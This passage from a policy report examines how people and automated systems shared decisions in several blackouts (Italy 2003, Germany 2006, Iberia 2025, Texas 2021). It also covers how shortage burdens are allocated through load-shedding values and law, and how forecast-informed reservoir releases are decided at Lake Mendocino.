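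The operators could have reduced demand much further by shutting down the pumps at Italian storage plants, which were using about 3,500 MW to move water uphill, nearly twelve times the reduction that ETRANS requested. UCTE considers this the appropriate response. Grid operators did this for one another in emergencies, but ETRANS and GRTN had no formal procedure for it. After the same two lines failed in 2000, the two companies and their French counterpart had adopted a procedure for exchanging information by fax. The ETRANS operator, who was alone on shift, sent no fax and did not call France.

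Once Italy was isolated, people had no realistic chance of preventing the collapse. Governors, automatic load shedding and the automatic disconnection of pumps held the frequency at about 49 Hz for a while. More power plants then disconnected, for reasons including low frequency and hot exhaust gases, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. Berizzi (2004), in *The Italian 2003 blackout*, attributes the collapse to automatic load shedding that could not cut enough demand to match the remaining supply.

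The countries involved disagreed about who had been slow. SFOE, the Swiss energy office, said that ETRANS had asked for help "immediately" and that Italy had reacted too slowly. According to UCTE's timeline, ten minutes passed before the call and another ten before Italy had complied. The Italian and French regulators, AEEG and CRE (2004), wrote their own report after they failed to agree with SFOE on an independent joint inquiry. UCTE was not neutral either, since it represented the companies it was investigating, and it found no fundamental fault in its own rules. The times of the calls and line failures are a firmer basis for conclusions than any of these verdicts.

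UCTE recommended mandatory emergency procedures between neighbouring grid operators, joint training, and criteria for how quickly operators must make the grid secure again after a failure. It also called for binding plans that coordinate automatic load shedding with the frequencies at which power plants disconnect. ETRANS began recruiting to put two operators on every shift.

### Germany, November 2006: a planned switching operation

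The third failure began with a deliberate human action. On 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz manually switched off a double high-voltage line between Conneforde and Diele, in northern Germany. It had prepared the switching with its neighbours for one to five o'clock the next morning, but then brought it forward. According to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, E.ON Netz told its neighbours about the change very late and did not prepare or check the new plan sufficiently. The European grid split at about 22:10, nearly three hours before the original starting time.

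With the double line off, the grid no longer passed the N-1 test for the loss of a single element. One line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, now carried almost as much power as the protective relays at its Wehrendorf end allowed. Those relays belonged to a neighbouring company and had different settings from those at E.ON Netz's end. E.ON Netz paid no particular attention to the difference and did not do enough to reduce the flow. A small increase in flow then disconnected the line, and other lines followed.

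Nobody could stop the cascade once it had started. It split the continental grid into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power in the western part, where supply was short. Automatic load shedding and reserves returned the frequency there to normal in about 20 minutes. UCTE credits automatic countermeasures, together with manual action a few minutes after the split, with preventing a blackout across Europe. But some plants made things worse: wind farms and other small plants disconnected in the west, which needed their power, while plants in the north-east, which already had too much power, reconnected without control.

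E.ON attributed the blackout of 4 November 2006 to "errors of human assessment" and ruled out a technical fault, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006). That explains the trigger but not the conditions that let one company's mistake spread across Europe. UCTE recommended that grid operators regularly run N-1 simulations on live data, link the results to their alarms, and use simulations to test remedies in advance. It also called for a shared real-time view of the European grid and more joint training.

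The safeguard missing in 2006 was a software check on a plan that people had made, whereas discussions of oversight usually concern a person who checks software. E.ON Netz had time to run this check before it switched anything off. Coordination has improved since. When the continental grid split again for about an hour on 8 January 2021, grid operators prevented any major effect on customers. CEENERGYNEWS reports that the investigators partly credited lessons from 2006.

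### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: 78 seconds

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, UCTE's successor, set up a panel of 49 experts, whose final report appeared on 20 March 2026. The panel concluded that many factors interacted and no single one was responsible (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and push the voltage up, while equipment that absorbs it brings the voltage down. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb it in fixed proportion to their output. If *p* is a plant's output and *k* a fixed ratio, the reactive power it absorbs is:

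*q* = *kp*

If a solar farm absorbs reactive power at a fixed ratio of 0.2 to its output (an illustrative figure), it absorbs 20 MVAr when producing 100 MW. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 MVAr, even if the voltage is already too high. If it disconnects, it absorbs none, so the voltage rises further and may cause the next plant to disconnect.

The times below come from the expert panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which describes the panel's final report in detail.

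| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | The grid oscillated; Spanish and French operators reconnected lines and reduced exports |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, along with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected in several regions |
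| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnected |

The last of the three large losses of generation came 78 seconds after the first rise in voltage. Automatic load shedding then worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (gruizlegal, 2026), which reproduces a section of the final report, states that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for only 16 seconds. Under the European scale for classifying incidents, a voltage deviation counts as a violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds.

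Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that could have absorbed more reactive power, but control-room operators had to connect them manually. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to decide on and connect the rest. Automatic equipment can also be slow. Bialek (2026) points out that the devices that adjust transformers' voltage are deliberately set to wait, to avoid operating unnecessarily.

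pv magazine reports the panel's finding that the operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what power plants were providing. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage that morning. If these fell between nine o'clock and half past twelve, operators made one about every two minutes, while the software that analyses a grid's security typically runs every five or ten minutes. They could therefore have changed the grid again before seeing an analysis of the previous change. EPRI, an American research institute, did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own Spanish power plants and have an interest in how others judge the grid operator. The review also notes that public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had.

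People might still have changed the outcome earlier in the day. A power plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how the Spanish grid operator replaced the plant overnight but decided, after assessing the grid in the morning, that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), explains that its daily calculations assume that all plants meet their obligations, but the panel found that several conventional plants had not provided the required reactive power. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, though this does not prove that replacing one plant would have been enough.

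The panel recommended controlling shunt reactors automatically, having plants respond to the voltage themselves, and providing a live display of remaining reserves. These measures do not require AI. For example, a simple controller can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a threshold set by engineers. The recommendations are voluntary, but Bialek reports that the Spanish grid operator has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage.

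### The four failures compared

| | Time people had | What they knew | What automatic devices did | Could a person have changed the outcome? | Advice on people and automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | More than an hour | Not that lines, or the alarm software, had failed | Disconnected lines and plants as the failure spread | Probably, by cutting 1,500 MW in northern Ohio | Better real-time data, training and certification |
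| Italy, September 2003 | 24 minutes | That a line was overloaded, but not that it had a 15-minute limit | Isolated Italy in 12 seconds, then delayed the collapse | Probably, by stopping the pumps early | Mandatory joint procedures and training; coordinated load shedding |
| Continental Europe, November 2006 | Enough to check the plan beforehand; none once the cascade began | Not that the grid would fail the N-1 test | Split the grid, then limited the blackout | Yes, by checking or postponing the switching | Regular simulations linked to alarms; joint training |
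| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | 78 seconds | The voltage, but not the shortfall in reactive power | Disconnected plants; load shedding did not help | Not in the last 78 seconds; perhaps that morning | Automatic reactors and a live display of reserves |

Automatic load shedding saved most of the European grid in 2006, delayed Italy's blackout by two and a half minutes in 2003 and did not help in Spain. In each case, it followed settings that people had chosen for the failures they expected.

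### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The time limits apply to any software because they depend on the grid, not on who or what decides. If a program had proposed connecting the remaining Spanish reactors at 12:32:00 and the operator had taken one minute to accept, the command would have gone out at 12:33:00. That is three seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected and 19 seconds before Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step. Human approval is too slow in such a case, so people have to set and test the automatic response in advance.

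Most of the AI tools described earlier in this report work on slower decisions, so the Ohio and Italy blackouts are better comparisons. A tool that calculated how long the San Bernardino line could withstand the overload, and listed shutting down pumps in Italy as a remedy, might have helped the lone operator at ETRANS. It could not have shut down the pumps itself unless the two companies had agreed on that beforehand.

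The Ohio failure is a warning for control rooms that let AI sort their alarms. FirstEnergy's software stopped issuing alarms, a fault that a regular test alarm would reveal. A language model can also fail by producing a plausible summary that omits the most important alarm, and a test alarm might get through without exposing that fault. Operators would need access to the original measurements and a habit of checking them.

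Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Relays and load-shedding equipment follow fixed rules, so investigators could establish why each device acted. A system that has learned from data may respond to an unusual grid in ways its designers did not foresee. Swissgrid expected that its forecasting model might do this under new market rules. None of the four failures began with software recommending a bad plan to a person, so they provide no evidence of how often operators would reject one.

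Investigators write hundreds of pages about a blackout but far less about the times a telephone call or a relay prevented one. Four blackouts can therefore show how people and automatic devices fail, but they can't be used to estimate which is more reliable.

### Restoring the supply

After a blackout, people have more time and more to decide as they restart plants and reconnect the separate islands of the grid. In the North American blackout, parts of the United States waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling cuts for more than a week. In Italy, supply returned to nearly all of the north before 08:00 and to Sicily at 21:40, about 18 hours after the collapse. UCTE judged the restoration successful but thought it could have been shorter if more plants had managed to keep themselves running or start without power from the grid.

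In 2006, most of the grid still had power, and operators rejoined its three parts in 38 minutes. Several attempts failed first because the operators could see only part of the network. Some local network companies reconnected customers without consulting the grid operator, which made the operator's work harder. UCTE noted that operators did not always train for failures that start in someone else's network.

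After the Iberian blackout, operators restored supply using power from neighbouring countries and plants that could start without the grid. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, while Portugal began with two of its own plants. Attempts to restore supply from local plants failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other Spanish regions, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Telephones failed at power plants and local network companies, some plants did not start as planned, and renewable plants that operators could not control disturbed the small, isolated sections of the grid that were already running. Restoration took just under 12 hours for Portugal's grid and about 15 and a half for Spain's high-voltage grid. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, called the recovery "quite rapid", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving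 monitoring, coordination*.

These accounts support keeping people who can run a grid manually. During restoration, operators have to improvise when a plant fails to start or a separately powered section of the grid collapses, often working by telephone and with poor measurements. The evidence that operators' skills are fading is weaker. Equipment and communications problems caused many of the delays, and none of the investigations measured whether operators lacked abilities that their predecessors had.

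Large blackouts are so rare that everyday work gives operators little practice in restoration. Someone who joined an Italian control room in 2004 could retire without seeing a national collapse. Daily switching does familiarise operators with the network and the people they telephone, and they would lose some of that familiarity if software took over the switching. They have to learn the rest through exercises. The Iberian panel recommended realistic tests of self-starting plants every three years, and joint restoration training for grid operators, local network companies and important grid users at least as often. At the minimum frequency, an operator would take part in about ten joint exercises in a 30-year career. EPRI notes that Europe has no common requirement for operators to train on simulators or hold a standard certificate.

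Control rooms need enough operators as well as skilled ones. A company that automates its routine work may decide that one person is enough on a quiet night, which is how many ETRANS had in its control room in September 2003. But restoring a grid means starting plants, switching lines and reconnecting customers in several places at once, and one person cannot handle all of that.

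## Who chooses the goal, and who goes without in a shortage?

An operator who restores a grid block by block decides which customers get power back first. In a shortage, she also decides which customers lose it, usually by following a plan that other people wrote. Regulators, legislators, utilities and software suppliers make most of these choices in advance. Some of these choices are lists of protected customers, and others are numbers, such as the value assigned to a megawatt-hour that a customer does not receive.

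### A small difference in value can decide everything

Suppose, with invented figures, that two districts need 100 MW each and only 140 MW is available, so 60 MW of demand has to go. Someone has valued each megawatt-hour that customers lose at $10,000 in the first district and $9,000 in the second. With *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the cuts in the two districts, the problem has the same form as dispatch:

minimise 10,000*x*₁ + 9,000*x*₂
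subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 60, and both cuts between 0 and 100

The software cuts all 60 MW from the second district because the modelled cost is $540,000 an hour, compared with $570,000 for cutting 30 MW from each. The second district loses 60% of its supply and the first loses none, because of a 10% difference in value. If an official raised the second district's value to $10,001, the whole cut would move to the first. If the values were exactly equal, every split would cost the same, and the result would depend on incidental details of the program.

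Nothing in this problem requires the software to spread the burden of a shortage among users. People who want it spread have to add that requirement, which they can do in several ways.

| Rule | Cut in first district | Cut in second district | Modelled cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 0 MW | 60 MW | $540,000 |
| No district loses more than 40 MW | 20 MW | 40 MW | $560,000 |
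| Deep cuts count for more than shallow ones | 28.4 MW | 31.6 MW | $568,000 |
| Equal cuts | 30 MW | 30 MW | $570,000 |
| Districts take turns, an hour each | 60 MW every other hour | 60 MW every other hour | $570,000 on average |

The 40 MW limit and the equal cuts are constraints. The rule about deep cuts changes the objective by squaring each cut before multiplying it by the district's value, so a small difference in value produces only a small difference in cuts. This makes it the safer choice for a utility with limited confidence in its valuations. Equal cuts cost $30,000 an hour (about 6%) more than the cheapest plan, and calculation cannot settle whether sharing is worth that.

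### What is a lost megawatt-hour worth?

Economists call the figure in the objective the value of lost load. It is the cost to customers of electricity they wanted and did not get, usually in dollars per megawatt-hour. *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), by the economic consultancy Brattle, estimated it for most of Texas from survey responses from 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses. ERCOT commissioned the study for the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas.

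| Customers | Value per MWh, one-hour outage | Value per MWh, 16-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | $3,964 | $1,091 |
| Small businesses | $666,907 | $239,280 |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 | $9,463 |
| All customers | $35,685 | $13,581 |

The figures for homes and businesses measure different things. The survey asked households whether they would pay a stated one-off fee for backup power during an outage, and asked businesses what the outage would probably cost them. On average, a household would pay about $7 to avoid an hour without power. According to Brattle's review of earlier studies, poorer households may name lower sums because they have less to spend, so a low value does not prove that they need electricity less. The figure for small businesses is very high because it is a moderate loss divided by very little electricity.

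ERCOT wanted the overall figure for planning. If a new power plant would prevent 100 megawatt-hours of cuts a year, a value of $35,000 per megawatt-hour makes the plant's contribution worth $3.5 million a year. Brattle did not propose using the separate values to decide whose power to cut, and the results would be harsh if someone did. If the first district contained medium and large businesses and the second contained homes, the software would take all 60 MW from the homes, at a modelled cost of about $238,000 an hour, against $801,000 for equal cuts.

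An objective built on the survey values would also favour leaving one house dark for 16 hours over rotating the outage through 16 houses for an hour each. Sixteen households would together pay about $112 to avoid one hour each without power, while a single household would pay about $31 to avoid 16 hours, because each additional hour adds less to the amount than the first. Households in which someone needs power for health reasons would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but the gap closes as outages lengthen, even though the danger to a patient presumably grows.

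Even the overall figure depends on which customers are included and how they are weighted. Brattle gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $25,000 to $53,000. Leaving out large customers connected directly to the transmission network, whose power utilities rarely cut, raises the estimate to $61,394. The regulator's staff preferred $30,000. Sanem Sergici, who co-wrote the study, told Utility Dive that the staff wanted to give small businesses less weight. Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability* reports that the commission adopted the consultants' estimates.

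### Who sets the numbers?

Regulators set many of the goals. The Texas Administrative Code allows, on average, one shortage in ten years that forces ERCOT to cut customers off, and it limits how long such an event may last and how much demand it may affect. Engineers test the grid against these limits in simulations. The limits don't specify which customers would lose power.

Market rules also reflect value judgements, above all the cap on wholesale prices. *Value of Lost Load* (Spees, Levitt and Snyder, 2024), a preliminary study for the grid operator in Alberta, Canada, suggests a cap of about $2,000 to $6,000 per megawatt-hour. A lower cap protects customers from extreme prices, while a higher one helps Alberta compete for imports and gives customers more reason to use less electricity. The suggested range is a compromise between these goals, not an estimate of what electricity is worth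 to anyone.

Grid operators usually decide how much demand to cut, while the companies that own the local wires choose which circuits to disconnect. Software suppliers can also set priorities, sometimes without anyone intending it. If load-shedding software weighted each district by its past electricity sales by default, and the utility never changed the setting, the software would favour the districts that had bought the most electricity.

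A utility marks the circuits that supply hospitals, police stations and other critical customers, and its load-shedding plan skips them. In the example, this would be a constraint rather than a weight, so no plan could break it, whatever the values in the objective. The protection covers a whole circuit, so a house that shares one with a hospital keeps its power, while a patient two streets away who uses a breathing machine may lose hers.

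Every protected circuit also lengthens the outages for everyone else. A utility has to hold some circuits back for automatic load shedding in case the frequency falls, and in ERCOT's area these must carry at least 25% of demand. Let *m* be the share of demand that operators have to cut by hand, *a* the share held back and *p* the share on protected circuits. If the utility rotates the cuts evenly over the remaining circuits, each of them is without power for this share of the time:

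*m* / (1 − *a* − *p*)

With *m* = 0.28, *a* = 0.25 and, for illustration, *p* = 0.20, each of those circuits is off 51% of the time. If the protected share, *p*, rises to 0.40, each is off 80% of the time, and at 0.47 nobody outside the list gets any power until the shortage eases.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to that limit during a winter storm. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, found that freezing equipment and gas shortages shut down power plants across the state. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW was unavailable, nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had ever recorded.

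Early on 15 February, ERCOT began ordering utilities to cut customers off to keep the grid from collapsing. The cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 MW. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* calls this the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, though some of these outages happened because ice brought down lines. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, including hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse.

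ERCOT set the total size of the power cuts, and the utilities chose which circuits to disconnect. Their plans protected hospitals and police stations. Large customers connected directly to the transmission network also tend to keep their power, according to Brattle, because utilities' load-shedding practices focus on the local networks. That left the cuts to fall on homes and smaller businesses on unprotected circuits. Utilities normally rotate cuts so that nobody is without power for long, but on 15 and 16 February ERCOT needed cuts of 14 to 28% of demand. Utilities had also reserved another 25% for automatic load shedding and excluded critical circuits, so they had too few circuits left to rotate the cuts properly and had to use some of the reserved ones.

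The lists also left out most of the gas production and processing sites that the investigators surveyed, so utilities cut power to some of the sites that supplied fuel to power stations. Loss of power caused between a fifth and a quarter of the fall in gas production over the whole storm, but the inquiry could not separate the effect of the weather from that of load shedding. It found that 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems were already in trouble before ERCOT ordered any cuts, so the omissions made the shortage worse but did not start it.

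A hospital is an obvious entry on a priority list, but few people would think to include the gas plant that fuels the hospital's electricity supply. Later in 2021, the Texas legislature ordered state bodies to map this supply chain and write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. Only facilities that have prepared to run in severe weather can qualify for the designation.

### A price set by order

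The wholesale price of electricity in Texas fell while millions of people had no power. At times on 15 February it was as low as about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, although the cap was $9,000. Cutting customers off, known as load shedding, reduces the demand that the dispatch software has to meet, and lower demand is cheaper to meet. According to a staff summary of the Supreme Court of Texas's decision in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Co.*, the pricing algorithm did not account for load shedding.

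The regulator thought this was wrong and ordered ERCOT that day to set prices at the cap. According to S&P Global (2021), it reasoned that scarcity is greatest when customers are losing their supply. A high price is supposed to bring out every available plant and persuade large customers to use less. The change took effect in the dispatch software in the five-minute interval at 22:15, according to a notice from ERCOT (2021). The regulator also told ERCOT in the first order to correct earlier prices. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Second Order Directing ERCOT to Take Action* (2021) withdrew that instruction a day later, with one of the three commissioners abstaining on the point.

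The second order also suspended a rule meant to protect customers by lowering the price cap once plants had earned a set amount in a year ($315,000 per megawatt). The lower cap was $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was greater. If gas cost more than $180 per unit, this cap would exceed the existing $9,000 cap, and gas was so expensive that the commission feared this would happen. No dispatch software would have corrected the formula, which was not written for such high gas prices, but the commissioners could because they knew the rule was meant to protect customers.

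The $9,000 price determined how much money changed hands, not whose power utilities cut. Luminant, an energy company, challenged the commission's orders, and more than two years after the storm an appeals court ruled that the commission had exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the orders on 14 June 2024 (Locke Lord, *Texas Supreme Court Issues Electric Opinion on PUC Orders*, 2024). The law firm Reed Smith explains that state law has two aims, market pricing and a reliable grid, that the first sometimes has to give way to the second, and that the court left the regulator to judge when. The legislature had set both objectives without weighting them, so the commissioners chose the weights during the emergency.

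In December 2021 the commission voted to cut the cap on wholesale electricity prices nearly in half, according to Klump (2021) in *Texas slaps down $9,000 power prices after blackout chaos*. Klump reports that the old policy had helped to cause huge increases in customers' bills. Freestone County Times' *Emergency Pricing Program (EPP) to Set New Limit on Wholesale Electricity Prices* gives the new cap as $5,000.

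### The Colorado thermostats

Utilities can avoid some blackouts through demand response, which means using prices or remote control to change customers' electricity use and help balance the grid. On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado around 90°F (32°C), the utility Xcel Energy remotely locked the thermostats in about 22,000 homes for several hours.

These customers had joined a voluntary programme called AC Rewards. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that they received a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards. In return, they let Xcel adjust their air conditioning when the grid was under strain. They could normally override the adjustment, but Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reports that they could not do so during an "energy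 emergency". Xcel declared one that day after an unexpected outage in Pueblo coincided with the heat. It was the first time in the programme's six years that customers had been unable to override.

Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's house and found the thermostat fixed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures of 88°F (31°C). Talarico told Denver7 that he had not known Xcel could lock him out. Emmett Romine, a vice-president at Xcel, replied that customers choose to join and agree to give up some control. Both accounts may well be true, since people often accept terms they have not read, and a clause Xcel had never used in six years would have been easy to forget.

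These customers were normally on the loop, but the emergency clause took them out of it on a day when overriding mattered most to them. Xcel had a practical reason for the lock. If everyone overrides on the hottest afternoon, the programme saves little just when the grid needs it. But the utility cannot tell from a thermostat whether someone in the house has heart disease. An override for medical reasons would have preserved most of the saving while letting someone who knows about the condition decide whether to use it.

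The burden was light compared with Texas, and the people who bore it had agreed to take part and were paid for it. They made up less than 2% of Xcel's roughly 1.3 million customers in the state. The relief for the grid was probably modest too. If each of the 22,000 homes had used 2 kilowatts less, an illustrative figure, demand would have fallen by 44 MW, which is less than one large data centre can use.

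### Should data centres lose power before homes?

In *S.B. No. 6* (2025), the Texas legislature decided whether some new customers must go without power in a shortage. A legislative committee's analysis of the bill says that large users should share the cuts to protect residential customers. The law responds to a rush of applications to connect to the grid. Sidley's *How New Law Transforms Large Load Power Projects in Texas* (2025) reports that large users had asked to connect 205,000 MW to ERCOT's grid by October 2025, up from 56,000 MW a year earlier, and that data centres accounted for 70% of this. The total is nearly three times the highest winter demand ERCOT had recorded by the end of the 2021 storm. Developers will not build everything they have requested, and the law requires them to disclose whether they have filed similar requests elsewhere in the state.

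The law gives ERCOT and the utilities three ways to reduce large users' demand:

| Measure | Who it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cuts | Customers that connect at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025 | While utilities are cutting off other customers |
| Orders to use backup generators or reduce demand | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with generators for at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy |
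| Paid reductions | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |

The utility and the customer must install any equipment needed for the compulsory cuts before the site connects. The law exempts critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities, which avoids repeating one of the mistakes of 2021. It also requires ERCOT to count the ordered reductions as load shedding when adjusting prices, so the market should not treat them as a fall in demand.

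Suppose the second district in the example contains an 80 MW data centre with enough generators to meet its entire demand. If ERCOT orders it to use them, the 60 MW shortage disappears and nobody loses electricity. The neighbours may breathe diesel exhaust, although the site must still comply with legal emissions limits. Without generators, the cut would affect the data centre's customers, which might include a hospital that stores its records there. Knowing only that a site is a data centre is therefore of little help in judging how much harm an interruption would do.

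The law, which Utility Dive called "landmark", largely exempts older sites. A data centre that connected in December 2025 avoids the compulsory cuts that apply to an identical one connected a month later, a distinction unrelated to the value of the electricity. Legislators often spare existing customers because they invested under the old rules, but here the exemption also means that the protection for homes will grow only as new sites open.

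### Would software take power from older homes?

In these three cases, no optimisation system chose which people went without. RAND warns that an AI system might send less energy to older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance, because it has no ethics of its own to stop it.

Suppose an old house needs 6 kilowatts to stay warm on a freezing night and a well-insulated new one needs 2. With 60 kilowatts to distribute, software can keep 10 old houses or 30 new ones warm. If its objective is to keep as many homes warm as possible, it gives all the power to the new houses. The people in the old houses, who may be poorer and whose rooms cool faster, get none. This happens even though the objective sounds humane and includes nothing about income or age.

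RAND presents this as a hypothetical. It would also be hard to do, since utilities usually cut off whole circuits, and old and new houses often share one. The risk is more realistic for software that controls individual thermostats, heat pumps or meters. It doesn't depend on AI, because any optimisation system with that objective would produce the same result. Guaranteeing every home a minimum supply, such as 1 kilowatt, would prevent the software from leaving old homes with nothing, though it could still favour efficient homes when distributing the rest.

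RAND recommends that regulators let companies test AI applications in a controlled setting before using them on the grid, and require power companies to report any use of AI. These reports would be more useful if they included the software's objective and constraints. A regulator who learns only that a utility uses AI for heating control would not discover the problem with the old houses.

### Explanation, appeal and a public choice of goals

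People who lose power can reasonably ask why they were cut off instead of others. In the shortage example, telling the second district that "the software minimised total cost" would be true but almost useless. It would be more useful to tell them that the utility valued their electricity at $1,000 per megawatt-hour less than their neighbours', who set that figure and why. The 2021 Texas legislation requires utilities to give customers information about involuntary load shedding. The timing of the information also matters. Talarico's thermostat displayed the reason for the lock, but he needed to know about the clause before he enrolled.

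There is no time to hear appeals while the grid's frequency is falling, so customers can appeal only beforehand, by asking for a place on the protected list, or afterwards, by challenging the rule. Someone has to check requests for protection, because a utility that accepted every claim would soon have no customers left to include in rotating outages. Brattle could not verify the claims of businesses that described themselves as critical in its survey. Appeals after the event are slow and best suit disputes about money. Luminant's case took more than three years, and although a court can repair some of the loss by ordering refunds, it cannot undo the harm of losing heat in February.

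The case for choosing the goals in public is stronger, because expertise does not settle what they should be. An engineer can calculate that 60 MW must be cut, but she has no special authority on whether a bakery should outrank a block of flats. The large-load law comes closest to a public choice among the cases here. Elected legislators passed it by 31 votes to none in the Senate and 103 to 25 in the House, and anyone can read which customers it covers. Public choice also has dangers. A majority can push the burden onto a minority, and few people have time to follow a regulator's technical hearings. Legislators could limit themselves to a few principles, such as the longest time any home may go without power, and leave engineers to turn them into constraints.

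Defenders of optimisation reply that rationing predates the software. An operator with a paper list of circuits also put some neighbourhoods ahead of others, and nobody could easily work out the priorities her list implied. Once a utility writes its priorities as numbers, other people can dispute them. They can calculate that equal cuts cost $30,000 more an hour and argue that fairness is worth the money. The Texas courts could examine the $9,000 price because commissioners had signed an order that contained it.

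That is a good argument for publishing the numbers, because in a supplier's settings file they are no more open to challenge than the old paper list. Numbers can also look more exact than they are. The two districts' values differ by 10%, while Brattle's confidence interval for Texas runs from about 30% below its estimate to nearly 50% above it. That range is too wide to show which district's electricity is worth more. Rotating the cuts between the districts would be much easier to defend to people in the second district than cutting all 60 MW from them.

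## Who decides how water is shared when software plans the releases?

At the reservoirs with the best public records, an engineer still decides each release. Software estimates how much water is coming and recommends how much to let out, while public agencies set the rules on how much flood risk to accept. The engineer usually has hours or days to decide, far longer than a control-room operator on a power grid. Her decision favours some people over others.

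### Keeping water or making room for a flood

If *S*ₜ is the water in a reservoir at the start of a period, *I*ₜ the inflow during it and *R*ₜ the release, the storage at the start of the next period is:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ + *I*ₜ − *R*ₜ

This leaves out evaporation. Once the reservoir is full, any surplus runs over the spillway, whether or not the river below can carry it. Keeping the reservoir emptier therefore reduces the flood risk but leaves less water for supply.

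Suppose a reservoir can hold 100 units of water and now holds 85, and there is a 20% chance of a storm that would add 30 (these figures are invented). If the engineer waits and the storm comes, the total is 115, so 15 units overflow and flood the town below. If she releases 15 units beforehand, at a rate the river can carry, storage falls to 70 and the storm fills the reservoir to 100. If no storm comes, she has lost 15 units that farms and households could have used.

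Let *F* be the damage from the flood and *W* the value of the 15 units. Waiting costs *F* with a probability of 0.2, and releasing costs *W* with a probability of 0.8. When the storm does come, the early release wastes nothing because the reservoir ends up full either way. Releasing therefore pays only if:

0.2*F* > 0.8*W*, or *F* > 4*W*

If the probability of a storm is *p*, releasing water early is worthwhile only if the flood damage, *F*, exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p* times the value of the water, *W*. That multiple is 19 when *p* is 5% and 1 when *p* is 50%. A meteorologist can estimate *p*, but someone else has to set the ratio of *F* to *W*, and a farmer and a resident of the flood plain would probably set it differently.

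Instead of stating a ratio, an agency can set a limit, such as a maximum 5% chance of overflow. In this example, the engineer must release water, whatever it is worth. But the limit also implies a ratio, since a 5% chance of overflow justifies a release only if the flood would cost at least 19 times as much as the lost water.

### Lake Mendocino: forecasts advise, the Army Corps decides

The US Army Corps of Engineers owns the dam that forms Lake Mendocino, in northern California. A guide curve shows how much water the lake should hold on each date, from 68,400 acre-feet in winter to 111,000 in summer. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The Corps controls releases when the lake is above the curve, and Sonoma Water, the local supply agency, controls them when it is below.

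Under rules from the 1950s, the Corps had to release any water above the curve as quickly as feasible, whatever the weather forecast. CBS News' *Sonoma County declares dry water supply for Russian River area* reports that in 2013 the Corps made room for more rain after a wet start to the season, but no more rain came and the releases continued until May. By then the lake was half full and much of the summer's supply was gone.

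Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, describe a trial of a more flexible method over two winters, 2018–19 and 2019–20. Engineers could keep up to 11,650 acre-feet above the winter curve if forecasts allowed it. The National Weather Service supplied a set of possible river flows for the next 15 days. For each one, the software calculated how full the lake would become if nobody released any water, then worked out the share of forecasts in which storage passed 111,000 acre-feet. A "risk curve" set the largest acceptable share for each point in those 15 days:

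(forecasts above 111,000 acre-feet at time *t*) / (all forecasts) ≤ *r*ₜ

In an invented example, the risk curve allows at most 10% of 50 forecasts to exceed the threshold on day five. If eight exceed it, the software recommends a release large enough to reduce that number to five, within the limits on downstream flow. The people who drew the risk curve therefore decided how cautious the software would be.

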